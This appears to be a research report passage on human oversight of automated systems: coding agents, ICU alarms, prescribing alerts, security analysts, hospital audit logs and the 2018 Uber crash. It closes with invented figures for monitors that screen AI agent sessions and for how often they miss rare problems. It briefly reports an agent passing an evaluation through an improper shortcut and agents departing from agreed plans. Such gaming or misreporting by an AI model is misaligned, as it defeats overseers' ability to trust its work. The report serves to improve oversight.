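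An interruption shows that the user noticed something, but users who don't interrupt may be reading every line or not looking at all. This leaves it unclear how closely experienced users were watching in the roughly 91% of their turns that they didn't interrupt. Interrupting also protects people less than approving actions beforehand when an action is quick and can't be undone. Without the approval prompt at step 34, the user with the Lisbon booking would have had to stop the agent in the moments before it paid.

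The data therefore support the claim that experienced users change how they step in, but give much weaker support to the claim that they have replaced approval with monitoring. Anthropic sells the product and holds the records, so independent figures would be valuable. Public collections of coding sessions exist, including SWE-chat, which Anthropic used for examples in its report on expertise. Outsiders could repeat the analysis on any collection that records refusals and interruptions, but they would first need to agree on a unit of analysis, such as turns or sessions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, also divides work into turns between human inputs but analyses supervision by session, so its percentages of sessions could not be compared with Anthropic's percentages of turns.

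### A survey of 203 developers

Surveys can cover several products at once, as well as habits that a company's records don't capture. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they had worked with coding agents over the past month or their most recent typical month. Half of them used agents daily, and most lived in the United States.

The researchers recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a paid research platform. Participants could receive $6, which attracted bots and careless answers. Of 583 submissions, the researchers first removed 122, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 from the social media group that had taken less than 13 minutes, and finally seven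 more after reading suspicious answers by hand, including one submission with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

Only a quarter of the social media submissions passed screening, compared with 87% of those from Prolific, although the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups. Strict screening was clearly necessary, but real developers who rush through a survey may also rush through approval prompts, so removing fast answers could have made the sample look more careful than developers in general.

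| Reported practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Watch the agent's output and intervene when needed | 57% |
| Inspect the changes made to the code | 56% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 52% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

The most common safeguard is a prompt asking the developer to approve an action, but many developers don't read these prompts closely. The survey asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who review code carefully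 evidently don't always review actions carefully, and some actions have effects that never appear in the code.

Although 64% of developers said they habitually approved at least one of the seven types of action without looking closely, the figures for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside services. If having the habit for one type were unrelated to having it for another, even a rate of 21% for each type would mean that about 81% of developers had it for at least one (1 − 0.79⁷ ≈ 0.81). The lower actual figure suggests that the same people approve several types of action without looking closely. About a third say they rarely or only sometimes do this for any type.

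Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu's team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more actions. Some respondents may also tick more boxes in general, which would link the two answers even if hearing about incidents and approving actions without close review were unrelated.

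Approving a familiar command without reading it closely can be sensible when checking takes more effort than it is likely to save. This reasoning is weaker for the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The survey had no question about whether those approvals were for the dangerous systems or for less important work.

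Sixty-nine percent of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with what agents write, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who inspected code changes were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, unlike a bare command.

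The survey's closest figure to a rate of opening logs is the 20% who log or audit actions, but it doesn't measure that rate. It could include people who save logs and never read them, and it might miss people who scroll through a trace after a failure but don't think of that as auditing. How often developers ask for a better record depends on the question. Ninety developers answered both of two open questions. When asked what would make them give the agent more freedom, 28% mentioned being able to see what it does, and 14% mentioned this when asked for the one thing they would fix or add.

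### Watching, waiting and skimming

Interviews suggest that the 57% who say they watch an agent's output may not watch it closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. These developers rarely monitored agents at work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who followed the log or the reasoning mostly skimmed it. The developers became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation dragged on.

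Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because developers divided their work into small tasks, which the agent finished before there was much to watch. Small tasks could also explain some of the difference from the survey, which took place a year later, when agents may have been doing longer tasks. The survey's wording also matters, since "watched and intervened when needed" could describe a developer who glanced at the screen twice.

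For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they used agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. Based on the drawings, the researchers distinguished monitoring from waiting, in which the agent keeps running while the developer does something else. One developer planned the next task while waiting, and another did other work or watched YouTube. A third read the output for a while, left, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong. The developers were thinking aloud while researchers watched, which should have encouraged them to pay attention, so waiting is probably at least as common when nobody is there.

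Many people also want to let an agent work while they wait. In Anthropic's session data, the longest runs before the agent stopped grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. Mackworth's observers, who had nothing to do but watch for signals, were already missing more of them after half an hour.

A small survey in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) suggests that experienced engineers prefer an agent that pauses at a few well-chosen points. Of 21 engineers, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was a subtle bug that passes review. These are stated preferences. Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested their agent, which learns when to ask, with real users.

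In Wu's survey, developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Much of the interrupting in Anthropic's data may therefore be ordinary correction of work in progress. That still requires attention, but someone checking whether the agent is building the right feature could easily overlook a command that reads a private folder.

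### What developers check instead

The developers whom Dhanorkar's team interviewed put more effort into checking finished work, but they often checked something easier than the work itself. Several treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a reliable account of what it then did. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". Relying on the plan is efficient unless the agent departs from it. The developer may then have the wrong idea of what the agent did and, judging by the coding-session records in the previous section, the agent's own report may not correct it.

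Others relied on tests, sometimes tests the agent had written. Passing tests are better evidence than a plan because they check what the code does, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. For example, if the agent searched through private files unnecessarily, the test results would not change.

When developers didn't know enough to judge an agent's work, they tended to trust it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He would count as a careful reviewer in most surveys, but he didn't know enough Go to judge the code. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

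How much people checked also depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask him how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A single figure for how often developers look is therefore hard to interpret, since the same person may read everything in one project and nothing in another.

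### Reading the whole record

One reason to rely on such substitutes is the length of the record. In a typical session in Anthropic's report on expertise, the user sent about four messages, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words after each. Reading those 9,600 words at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes, not including time to check them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

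Some people do read the record, usually because it is their job. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, studied a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well agents carry out research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to calculate the two averages for each fly and then average across all the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted error and the agent initially passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent reached the result.

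A quick look at the output or a test of only the final number would not have caught this, and the agent might well have got a wrong answer for the next group of flies. But the team knew the standard method and, having set up the task to compare agents, had time to find the fault. An office worker who asks an agent for an average from a spreadsheet usually has no reason or time to check which rows it used.

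The lead researcher also had a quicker check for another task, in which agents classified the leg movements of walking flies. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time, and could see at a glance, without reading the log, whether the two lines rose and fell alternately as they should. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. The plot would not reveal every error. For example, it would still look right if the agent shifted all its labels by one video frame.

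Samir Passi worked on both the interviews and the fieldwork, so the two are not entirely independent. They also cover people with very different goals, since the developers wanted finished software and the laboratory team wanted to know how agents fail. Only the laboratory team made reading traces a regular part of its work.

### What each method misses

| Method | What it records well | What it misses |
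|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Approvals, refusals, interruptions and their timing, for very many people | Whether anyone read or understood the screen; people who have switched prompts off |
| Surveys | Habits across different products, with comparisons between groups | Habits that people misremember or prefer not to admit; people who don't finish surveys |
| Interviews | Reasons, substitutes for reading and differences between tasks | How common each habit is; anything people do without noticing |
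| Observation | When attention moves to something else | Behaviour without an observer, and changes over months |

Usage records can overstate how often people look, since an open panel may go unread, or understate it, since a developer may inspect the changes in a separate program that the agent's maker can't see. Survey respondents probably overstate their care, which makes it more convincing when 64% admit to frequently approving without close review. Public discussions are a poor substitute for any of these methods. Park and colleagues coded a sample of Reddit threads and found 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring, but people may just find reviewing more interesting to write about.

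Testing the claim that developers move from approving to monitoring requires combining these methods. Anthropic has counts of approvals and interruptions but doesn't know where users were looking. Wu and colleagues asked about both habits but had no records of behaviour. They propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that people review prompts less closely if they watch and interrupt. A study could test this by recording the screens and decisions of the same volunteers for several weeks and inserting a few harmless test requests that a careful reader would refuse.

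### People outside software

None of these studies measured how often people outside software open an agent's activity history, a privacy dashboard or an AI audit log. Anthropic's report on expertise comes closest to covering these people, because a language model inferred users' occupations from their sessions. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software and related jobs ended in verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. Success required evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation, so a lawyer, for example, could meet that standard without reading any commands.

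The report also found that people with more knowledge of the task succeeded more often, whatever their occupation. This is limited evidence that an accountant who can't program may still supervise an agent well on accounting. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify, so people who checked more were more likely to count as experts. Success at the task also doesn't show whether the agent did anything else along the way.

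Older studies of permissions and warnings offer a rough comparison. Few Android users looked at an app's permissions when installing it, and Chrome users hardly ever opened the longer explanation of a connection warning. Those screens were much shorter than an agent's trace, and the Android list appeared automatically. Ordinary users probably don't open traces much more often, though a serious mistake or an unfamiliar product could make them curious.

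Developers' habits are also an uncertain guide to how often other people look. Developers can read more of the record and may have to answer for the result, so they probably look more often. But they can also inspect code changes and run tests, so they need the log less. The user with the Lisbon booking can't do either and would have to open the trace or the hotel's own page.

Anyone reporting an opening rate would also have to say whether it counts users or traces. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent 20 bookings to make, and 300 of them open one trace each. A company could report that 30% of its users open traces, although people opened only 1.5% of the traces (300 of 20,000). The lower figure is the better estimate of the chance that anyone looks at a particular booking, and some of those 300 people will have looked only after the agent had paid.

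## Field studies and accident reports from hospitals, security teams and transport

Nurses respond to alarms from bedside monitors, security analysts investigate alerts about computer networks, hospital privacy staff check who has opened patients' records, and test drivers supervise self-driving cars. Unlike most users of AI agents, these workers have training, instructions and an employer who expects them to check for problems. Field studies can follow this work, which has real consequences, for months or years, but researchers can seldom count the problems that everybody missed.

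### Alarms at the bedside

Patient monitors sound an alarm when a value such as heart rate or blood pressure crosses a limit. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* reports a 31-day count of alarms in one intensive care unit (ICU) with an average of 20 occupied beds. The monitors raised 600,452 alarms, about 41 per occupied bed per hour, and staff acted on 5% of them. Ventilators added an estimated 172,061 alarms. Other units seem to be quieter. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours of observation in a coronary care unit, about 11 an hour, although an observer may miss short alarms that a computer records.

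A nurse may leave many alarms unchecked for lack of time rather than inattention. If a nurse in the first unit has two patients and needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking them all would take 41 minutes of every hour. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that ICU nurses spend 35% of their working time, or 21 minutes an hour, reacting to alarms. A unit with these numbers has too many alarms or too few nurses, and telling the nurses to concentrate would not make up the 20-minute shortfall.

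Limited authority can also slow the response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes a hospital where nurses intervene after an alarm in consultation with physicians or on their orders. A nurse who notices an alarm at once and understands it may therefore still have to wait for a physician.

Published estimates of the share of false alarms range from 15% to 99.5%, partly because "false" can mean different things. A loose sensor can trigger a false alarm, whereas a brief fall in a patient's oxygen level triggers a valid alarm that needs no response if the level recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5% for false alarms. An international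 standard for medical equipment defines an actionable alarm as one after which staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, which quotes the standard, puts the actionable share of ICU alarms below 23%.

The 5% of alarms that staff acted on may include some that didn't require action and exclude some that did. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored the monitor data of 461 ICU patients so that nurse scientists could judge 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms afterwards. This kind of review can establish how many alarms were false, but because it examines only alarms, it doesn't count emergencies in which no alarm sounded.

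Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or switch them off inappropriately, and US authorities have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, the desensitisation that comes from hearing too many alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. It is less clear how fatigue builds up. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and people may not notice their own desensitisation.

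The obvious remedy is to have fewer alarms, which is the aim of *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*. Removing one source of unneeded alarms at a time may not achieve much. In the unit with 600,452 alarms, blood pressure caused 46% of those that led to no action. Even if the hospital removed all of these without losing a useful alarm, the share of alarms that staff acted on would rise only from 5% to about 9%.

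A short delay before each alarm would reduce more types of alarm at once, because many values return to normal within seconds, but it would also postpone the warning of a real emergency. A trial of quieter monitors therefore has to measure how quickly staff reach patients in trouble and how many emergencies the monitors miss, as well as the number of alarms.

### Alerts that doctors override

Alerts in prescribing software are closer to approval prompts. If the software finds a possible problem with a doctor's order, such as an allergy or an interaction between two drugs, it shows an alert that the doctor can accept or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of these alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and evaluators judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

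A high rate of overridden alerts can reflect good judgement or dangerous habit. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for people with poor kidney function.

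| | Drug-interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in three years | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Overridden | 60% | 78% |
| Overrides that evaluators examined | 496 | 289 |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 68% | 29% |

Many of the appropriate kidney overrides concerned patients whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was fluctuating around the limit for the drug, which the doctor knew but the alert did not take into account. Of the inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, more than a quarter exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, and about a fifth to a risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

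These results don't give a hit rate, because the evaluators examined only the alerts that doctors overrode. In the interaction study, doctors accepted about 9,900 alerts and overrode 14,900. If the sampled overrides were typical, about 4,700 were mistakes. The doctors' hit rate would then be 68% if every accepted alert was a real problem, but only 51% if half were. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the estimate of 4,700 mistakes is also uncertain. Neither hit rate would include dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert.

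Prescribers who saw up to 20 kidney alerts overrode an average of 70% of them, while the override rate was 90.5% among those who saw more. Prescribers who saw more alerts may have become habituated to them, or they may have learned which ones were harmless. The evaluators judged overrides by the prescribers who overrode most to be a little less appropriate than those by other prescribers, which slightly favours habituation.

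Better selection of alerts may change how doctors respond. The designers of the interaction alerts had screened out many unimportant warnings, and the 60% override rate is near the bottom of the review's range for interaction alerts, 56% to 96%. There was no comparison group without screening, so other differences between hospitals could explain the low rate. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, but a doctor who overrode every alert in that sample would have been right about 93% of the time.

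### What security analysts mean by a false positive

A security operations centre, or SOC, is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its analysts work mainly from a program that combines logs and alerts from many sources into alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The paper's title, *99% False Positives*, comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

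Most of that 99% turned out to be what interviewees called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. Interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, in which nothing relevant has happened. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java on hundreds of machines whose owner has decided to keep it. Such an alert resembles a valid bedside alarm that needs no action. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because the missing information is about the organisation.

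Analysts get that information from experience, colleagues and whatever records they can reach. One team investigated why a customer had no traffic on a Friday before learning that its offices had different working days. Another spent time on a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team sat next to them and knew nothing about it. An analyst serving government customers may never be allowed to see a diagram of the network they are protecting. These problems came from poor communication or restricted access, so closer attention would not have solved them.

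There are also too many alerts for a person to read them all. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one SOC received over four years, or about 79,000 a day, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At one second per alert, a person would need 22 hours to read a day's alerts. Slides by Yang (2024) identify the SOC as the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and list 227 reports of true attacks between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. Comparing alerts with such reports is one of the few ways to check in the field which attacks the alerts capture, although undiscovered attacks would be missing from the reports too.

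Even a correct alarm can have no effect if the person who sees it can't act on it. Several SOCs in the interviews belonged to firms that monitor other companies' networks. An analyst at one said the team could notify a customer but had no authority to shut down communications. Some firms feared fines or looking incompetent, so their analysts passed on almost anything suspicious. This protects the firm but raises the false alarm rate for the customer, who has to sort through the alarms.

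Alahmadi and colleagues describe the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool raised an alarm about the attackers' malicious software. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which didn't act on it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that many earlier false alarms may have made the Minneapolis team sceptical, but the sequence of events doesn't establish this.

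Interviews record analysts' opinions of alarms but don't measure how accurately they judge them, and managers had arranged access to many of the participants. Practitioners also disagree. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that managers and analysts held conflicting views of their SOC's problems, and its interviewees did not regard false positives as a major issue. Practitioners who disagree about false positives could be describing the same alarms if only some of them count benign triggers as false positives.

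### Correct decisions without correct reasons

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve full-time analysts at one European SOC 30 minutes each to judge six past cases from their own workplace, with their usual tools and access rights. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why.

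The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 judgements (83%) but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, eleven analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about traffic that a firewall rule allowed for software developers, but only one could explain why. Some analysts confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal.

Intuition built on experience can be reliable, and five minutes per case left the analysts little time to write. But a wrong reason may lead the next analyst to the wrong decision in another case. Two of the six cases were real threats, and the analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 judgements. Real threats are far rarer at work, so the 83% doesn't predict how many attacks this team would catch.

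Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database that listed each machine's purpose. The strongest participants compared several log fields and looked up the machine in that database. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and explained a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". Experience did not predict good explanations, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

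The study's answer key labels a set of Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but according to a footnote in the paper, the machine should never have sent this traffic and the alarm was true. If people who had weeks to prepare a case can disagree about it, a SOC can't expect to know its actual miss rate from day-to-day records.

The analysts in this exercise were not allowed to use AI, which was not part of their normal work, though it is becoming part of analysts' work elsewhere. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts used language models mainly to understand material and seldom to decide about an alert. That use seems sensible, since many of Moosmann's participants had the facts available but couldn't put them together.

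But AI summaries can introduce their own errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes earlier research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or misstated facts. When analysts wrote summaries with the model, the work could take less effort, and the results were more readable and consistent. For the paper's own study, the researchers built an AI assistant and worked as analysts in a security operations center while observing how colleagues used it. This let them see habits that interviews would miss, although colleagues may judge a tool more favorably when its makers work beside them.

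Other systems take decisions away from analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one that imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically and pass on critical ones. It reportedly reduced the workload and had a low miss rate. But if analysts had wrongly dismissed a certain kind of attack, the system could learn to dismiss it too, and nobody would see those alerts. A miss rate calculated against the same analysts' decisions would not include these errors.

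A test with known attacks avoids this difficulty. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents such a test, with the attacks already labelled. An AI system starts from a single alert and searches recorded data for evidence. The test measures how well the AI investigates by itself, not whether an analyst would catch its mistakes.

### Who opened the patient's record

Hospital staff can often open the records of patients they don't treat, because a patient could die if a record were locked in an emergency. To deter snooping, hospitals log every access, and privacy or compliance officers are supposed to check the logs for improper access. According to an announcement in MedCity News (2014) of a talk on the subject, these logs held too many entries for compliance officers to monitor in practice. Unlike a nurse or a SOC analyst, an officer with only the log has no alarm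 to start from.

Many hospitals use rules to select log entries for review, such as accesses to the record of a relative or co-worker. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) noted in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers had done little to test whether these rules detect inappropriate behaviour.

Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre approached the problem from the other side, by looking for accesses that have an innocent explanation. A log easily answers who opened a record but not why, as Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, pointed out. Their method searches the hospital's other data for a connection between the patient and the employee, such as an appointment. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), they added patients' diagnoses, which can link a patient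 to staff who treat that condition. The software removes the accesses it can explain, and the officer reviews the rest by hand. An invented example shows how this works:

| Who opened the record of a patient with cancer | What the hospital's data contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her family doctor | An appointment that morning | Explained and removed |
| A nurse on the cancer ward | A diagnosis that the ward treats | Explained and removed |
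| A clerk in the eye clinic | No connection | Left for the officer |
| Another cancer nurse, who is her neighbour and curious | A diagnosis that the ward treats | Explained and removed |

The clerk may have had a good reason that nobody recorded, while the neighbour's bad reason looked legitimate. Filtering out explained accesses leaves fewer entries to review, but it relies on the plausible reason being the real one. It usually is, but when it isn't, the improper access ends up among the entries that nobody reads. The search for a passport number in the Lisbon booking would probably be filtered out this way, since the form required the number. A hospital can reduce this risk by applying some rules even to explained accesses and by having officers check a random sample of the entries the software removed.

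In a presentation, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (Internet2, 2017), Fabbri said that the method filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. He had founded a company to sell it, so an independent figure would be more convincing. If a hospital logs a million accesses a month, filtering out 95% leaves 50,000 for review, while filtering out 99% leaves 10,000. At two minutes each, even 10,000 reviews would take about 330 hours, or a month's work for two people. Fabbri's software therefore also ranks accesses by how suspicious they are, so that officers can start with the most suspicious and stop when they run out of time.

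Expert analysts and privacy and security officers need different things from the same log, so Duffy, Nyemba and colleagues planned separate interfaces for them in *Requirements and design for an extensible toolkit for analyzing EMR audit logs*. Patients could also help, because even without training in auditing they would immediately recognise a neighbour's name, which an officer could not do. American law entitles them to request an account of certain disclosures of their health information, according to the patent *System for explanation-based auditing of medical records data*.

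### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source on the crash is the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

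The car drove itself along a fixed route. Its operator had to watch the road and the system, and take control in an emergency. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including practice with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It taught operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

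A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

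The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer just before the car hit Herzberg.

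The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. That label is easier to defend here than for a pilot who misses one indication among many, because she had been told to watch the road and had full authority to take over, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. But the NTSB also listed several failures by Uber as contributing causes, and its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

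| Type of failure | Before the crash | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The operator repeatedly looked towards her phone | A camera system sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds |
| Staffing | Uber had replaced two operators per car with one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars | Two people in each car, with the passenger as a second monitor |
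| Follow-up | Managers rarely checked recordings of operators | The camera system reports lapses to a supervisor, who examines the video |
| Technical backup | The car maker's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove | Both systems can brake, and Uber's no longer waits a second |

Uber managers could check for phone use by viewing recordings from the cameras inside the cars, but the company said they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy this way. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened, and no colleague had reported her.

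A small random sample of images might have revealed her habit of looking down. If she looked down on other trips as often as on this one, about a third of the time, ten still images from random moments of driving would have had a 98% chance of showing her looking down at least once (1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). One such image could be innocent, but three or four would have been a reason to watch the video. Supervisors would need far more images to find a rare failure of the car.

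Uber could also have learned from random checks how common phone use was. The company kept records only of checks that found a violation, so the 18 operators could have come from 50 checks or 5,000. The NTSB could not fill that gap, because it investigated only one trip, which it chose because someone had died. An accident report can show in detail what went wrong on one trip, but not how many distracted operators finished their shifts without incident, or how often attentive operators also reacted too late.

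For the same reason, it is hard to tell which of the later changes helped. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so a year without incidents there could be due as much to the speed limit as to the second operator or the camera.

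## Reviewing AI systems for safety problems

Like hospital privacy officers, safety staff who look for serious misbehaviour, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, have far more records than they can read. One remedy is pre-screening, in which an automated monitor chooses which cases a person sees.

### A review queue in numbers

Suppose a company has records of 100,000 agent sessions, and 100 of them contain a real problem. At five minutes each, one person would need about four years to read them all. The company therefore uses a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate. The monitor flags 90 of the sessions with real problems and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 4.3% of the 2,088 sessions in the review queue contain a real problem. Reading the queue takes one reviewer 174 hours, or about a month of work. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 90 problems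 in the queue finds 54 of the original 100.

All these figures are invented. Changing one at a time shows what each is worth:

| Change | Sessions in the queue | Share with a real problem | Problems found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,088 | 4.3% | 54 | 174 |
| Monitor catches 95% of problems | 2,093 | 4.5% | 57 | 174 |
| Monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions | 1,089 | 8.3% | 54 | 91 |
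| Reviewer catches 80% of problems in the queue | 2,088 | 4.3% | 72 | 174 |
| Reviewer needs 2.5 minutes per session | 2,088 | 4.3% | 54 | 87 |
| Only 10 sessions contain a problem | 2,009 | 0.4% | 5 | 167 |

The monitor misses 10 problems and the reviewer misses 36, so improving the reviewer would add the most to the number found. A perfect reviewer would raise the total to 90, compared with 60 for a perfect monitor. Reducing false alarms would not uncover more problems by itself, but it would save a lot of time. With a false alarm rate of 1%, two people could each read the whole queue in a combined 182 hours, only slightly more than one person needed before. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the 90 flagged problems, or about 76. In practice, both would probably overlook some of the same obscure entries, so the gain would be smaller.

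When only 10 sessions contain a problem, the queue is almost as long as before, but the reviewer works about 31 hours for each problem found instead of three hours. A manager who saw only the results might well cut the reviewer's hours.

The problems that the monitor misses are very hard to find. In the original example, ten of them are among 97,912 unflagged sessions. Reading a random 1,000 of those sessions would take 83 hours and have about a 10% chance of including a missed problem. Random checks would have exposed a habit as frequent as the Uber driver's glances at her phone, but they can't measure how often a monitor misses something this rare. Planted test cases can measure that, at least for the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant.

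A false alarm rate can also be measured per action instead of per session, and a low rate per action can produce a high rate per session. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A typical session in the coding-session records has 59 actions. If the classifier's errors were independent, 21% of harmless sessions of that length would contain at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure. Assuming independence again, to flag only 2% of these sessions, a monitor could flag no more than about one harmless action in 3,000.

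### When people noticed the 2026 incidents

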